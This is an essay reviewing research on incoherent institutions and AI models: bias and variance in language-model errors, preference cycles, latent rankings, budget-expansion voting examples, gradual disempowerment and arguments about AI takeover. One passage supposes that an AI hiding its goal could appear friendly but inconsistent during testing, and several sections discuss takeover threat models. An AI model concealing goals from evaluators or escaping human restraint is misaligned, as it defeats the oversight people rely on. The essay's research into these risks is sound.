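Sohl-Dickstein called the study a pilot and suggested a more objective test for organisations: measuring how much of their money or staff time they spend on activities not directly linked to their mission. That would measure waste better than a voting record does, but someone would have to decide what the mission is, and the members of a divided board may disagree about it.

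Even if the rankings are right, they may not be reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein estimates an entity's effective power as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. If capability grows faster than that fraction shrinks, the entity becomes more effective as it becomes less coherent. Another commenter gives the example of Google, which is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but much more capable.

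### Bias and variance in AI models

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced impressions with measurements of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error.

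Suppose the right answer is A and a model sometimes answers B. In one version of the measure, a wrong answer counts as an error of 2.

| Share of attempts that answer B | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The model in the last row is right nine times out of ten but has the highest error-incoherence, because its few errors are mostly scatter. The model in the first row makes the same mistake every time.

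Hägele and colleagues tested models on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were also less consistent, though about equally accurate, so the pattern wasn't only due to hard questions taking longer.

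Model size had a less regular effect. In one family of models, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were no more consistent than those of smaller models, and sometimes less so. In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards a target. Making these models larger reduced bias faster than variance.

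The researchers concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their example, an AI system meant to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that a ratio can't support this conclusion. A model that almost never errs can score as highly incoherent, as the table shows, and a rock counts as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more exact. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and call the effect of long tasks their most robust finding.

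Variance can also be a sign of good play. Someone who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability is pursuing a single goal in a way that no opponent can exploit.

A defender of the paper argues that a very capable system with a fixed wrong goal should fail the same way repeatedly, so scattered failures are some evidence against such a goal. The critic replies that a system hiding its goal would look friendly but inconsistent during a test. The defender's argument seems reasonable for the models in the study, which date from 2025 or earlier, but it doesn't show how much damage a powerful system's scattered failures would do.

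### Variance and voting cycles are different faults

A committee can have a majority cycle without any variance, since Condorcet's three voters will vote the same way every time if they keep the same rankings. The table compares them with three other choosers. The first has the ranking ABC but makes random slips. The second picks one of Condorcet's three rankings at random each time and follows it. The third takes a majority vote among 101 answers produced the second way.

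| Chooser | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet's committee | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ranking ABC, with a slip one time in three | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| One of the three rankings, picked at random | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Majority of 101 such answers | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The chooser who slips is erratic without having a cycle in its usual choices, whereas the committee has a cycle and is perfectly predictable. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from a model reduces variance and leaves bias unchanged. Averaging doesn't remove a cycle either, and in the last row it makes an erratic cycle reliable.

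Measuring variance is therefore not a substitute for looking for cycles directly. *Utility Engineering* (2025) looked for them by asking language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Cycles became rarer in larger models, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes contained one. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) disputes that larger models are more coherent. Using 100 series of related statements, it gave the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini a coherence score of 74.3% and the larger GPT-5.4 a score of 58.6%, even when both could reason before answering.

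### A parliament inside a language model

A model's cycles might come from the same source as a committee's. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this with seven models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The models chose repeatedly between pairs of jokes, potential victims of a runaway car, cities by population and isotopes by half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers varied the wording and item order.

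The usual explanation for a model's inconsistent choices is that it has one ranking and makes random slips. If so, a model that usually picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In the table, the chooser that picks a ranking at random fails this test because it picks A over C only a third of the time.

In nearly every case, the real models also failed the test by more than a single ranking with some errors could explain. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

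Chawla and colleagues then assumed that a model draws on several consistent rankings, each with a certain probability. In most cases, this assumption, which they call a "parliament of thoughts", predicted choices held back from the analysis at least as well as a single ranking did. A language model learns from text by millions of people with incompatible values, so its answers might combine their views much as a vote does.

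The number of rankings varied by task. Gemma 4 31B seemed to have one ranking for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes. Some models also seemed to have several rankings of city populations, which can't reflect a conflict of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third of the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion.

The researchers don't claim to have found separate rankings inside a model, only that it behaves as if it had them. Their method also can't rule out errors that affect several comparisons at once. The comparison with a parliament is limited too, because committee members can foresee later votes, trade favours or sign a contract to give up their vetoes, while nothing in the study suggests that a model's rankings bargain with one another. The study supports the idea that a mixture of consistent views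 can produce cycles outside committees, but it doesn't show how much harm such a mixture could do.

### A budget that every faction wants to enlarge

People who disagree about how to use power can still agree that they want more of it. Suppose a development agency has three equal factions and takes its money from nearby towns, which have no vote. It can spend its whole budget on canals, roads or mines. The table shows how much each faction gains for every $100 million spent.

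| Use | Faction 1 | Faction 2 | Faction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canals | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Roads | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Mines | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A majority prefers canals to roads, roads to mines, and mines to canals, whatever the size of the budget. But if someone proposes raising the budget from $100 million to $200 million for the same use, every faction's gain doubles. The motion passes unanimously whether the money is going to canals, roads or mines, so it would pass even if each faction had a veto.

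The agency therefore has consistent preferences about the size of its budget but cyclic ones about how to spend it. If frequent changes of plan waste 40% of the $200 million, the agency still spends $120 million on building, more than a perfectly consistent agency whose budget stayed at $100 million would. The towns lose an extra $100 million regardless of how much the agency wastes.

This result depends on each faction preferring even its least favourite use to leaving the money with the towns, so deep enough disagreement can protect outsiders. Suppose each faction instead loses 6 per $100 million when its least favourite project goes ahead, perhaps because the project would damage its own land. If all three uses are equally likely, each faction expects (3 + 2 − 6)/3 = −1/3 per $100 million, so all three vote against a larger budget.

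The factions must also vote on the size of the budget separately from its use. If one motion can change both and the factions vote sincerely, someone who controls the agenda can use the cycle to shrink the agency.

| Current plan | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Canals, $200 million | Mines, $140 million | Factions 2 and 3 |
| Mines, $140 million | Roads, $98 million | Factions 1 and 2 |
| Roads, $98 million | Canals, $69 million | Factions 1 and 3 |

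The agency is building canals again with about a third of the money, and every faction is worse off. This is a money pump, which here benefits the towns. But it works only while the person running it can keep a motion to restore the budget off the agenda, because all three factions would vote for it.

### Harm from a setter and harm from changes of plan

An agenda setter can also use a divided body's power to pursue their own goal, as in Ali and colleagues' theorem. If the setter's favourite policy harms outsiders, the harm can be as steady as under a dictator. Outsiders who know the setter's aims can predict the harm, and a new setter might stop it.

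Changes of plan can do harm that nobody intends. Suppose the agency floods a valley for a canal, then abandons the canal the next year and opens a mine that pollutes the river. No faction wanted both, and a consistent agency would have done only one kind of damage. Hägele and colleagues make a similar point about AI systems that act in the world. Variance usually builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it, and many actions cannot be reversed. The damage an erratic body does therefore depends on how much it can do before anyone can stop it.

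The towns would need different protections in each case. Replacing the chair helps if the chair is steering the agency, but not if all three factions want a bigger budget. A waiting period before large projects could prevent some of the damage from changes of plan, but it wouldn't stop a patient agenda setter. A firm limit on the budget would help in every case, though the factions would have a shared reason to remove it.

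### Firms and states that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms and states could come to neglect human interests without anyone planning it. States currently need people to pay taxes, work and serve in the army, and firms need workers and customers, so both have a reason to treat people fairly well. That reason weakens if AI systems take over most of these roles. Competition speeds up the change, because firms and states that keep humans in charge may lose to those that don't.

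The budget example fits this account best. The members of an institution don't have to agree on what it is for, as long as they agree that it should have more revenue. Suppose the towns also supply the agency's workers, who can strike when the levy rises too far. If machines replace the workers, the towns lose this influence even though the agency's goals haven't changed.

The same process could strengthen an agenda setter. Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers and officials can refuse orders, which limits what even a dictator can do. AI systems that always obeyed would remove this check. Their account depends on steady incentives and gives less weight to harm from frequent changes of plan.

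They also cite a description of corporations as machines that enforce "a singleness of purpose", but their argument doesn't depend on it. If firms that replace their workers outcompete the rest, the economy will move toward replacing workers even if each firm is inconsistent about everything else.

The evidence for this process is indirect. States that live on oil revenue tend to depend less on their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as a model for states that live on taxes from AI. But oil cannot replace a civil service or an army, so the comparison covers only part of what they fear. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such accounts also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Shareholders and voters who saw they were losing control would also have reason to resist while they still had some.

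### Why haven't corporations taken over?

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, tests the usual argument for an AI catastrophe by applying it to corporations. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, and they can do far more than any individual can. The argument therefore implies that they will take control of the future from everyone else, but few people consider them a danger on that scale.

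Grace mentions three things that may protect people from corporations. Corporations consist of humans, who can restrain them, or they may not be intelligent enough or coherent enough to be dangerous. Whichever is right, anyone who argues that AI is dangerous has to explain why the same thing wouldn't protect people from AI.

The evidence about companies gives little support to the idea that incoherence protects people. The Israeli boards seldom overruled their CEOs, and nobody seems to have documented a majority cycle in a real company. A more likely protection is that companies depend on people, a restraint that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken.

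Incoherence may still offer some protection, because a body without a consistent goal seems less likely to carry out a plan that needs many coordinated steps. Grace distinguishes a maximiser, which would take any effective opportunity to reach its goal, from a "pseudo-agent", which pushes towards a goal in many situations but doesn't search for every way to reach it. The development agency could be a pseudo-agent. Its factions vote for more money whenever someone proposes it, but they may never agree on a long plan to conquer the towns. However, an agenda setter could supply the coordination that such a plan needs.

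An incoherent body might also try to correct itself, but Grace doubts that this would always work. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If they notice a problem with oranges and pears and decide to value the two equally, the cycle remains. They still prefer pears to apples and apples to bananas, but now treat bananas, oranges and pears as equally good.

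*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies to Grace that the fairer comparison is with the governments of the United States and China, which are much more powerful than any company. The US government gets its budget from Congress, which Shepsle called a "they", not an "it". Members of Congress fund one of the most powerful organisations in the world even though they don't share a single intention.

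Governments have also used their power to do great harm. Kulveit and colleagues mention states that seized their citizens' property and used their control of information to justify it. They add that every harmful system in history has relied on people, so those people had some influence, and any system that failed to meet their basic needs eventually collapsed.
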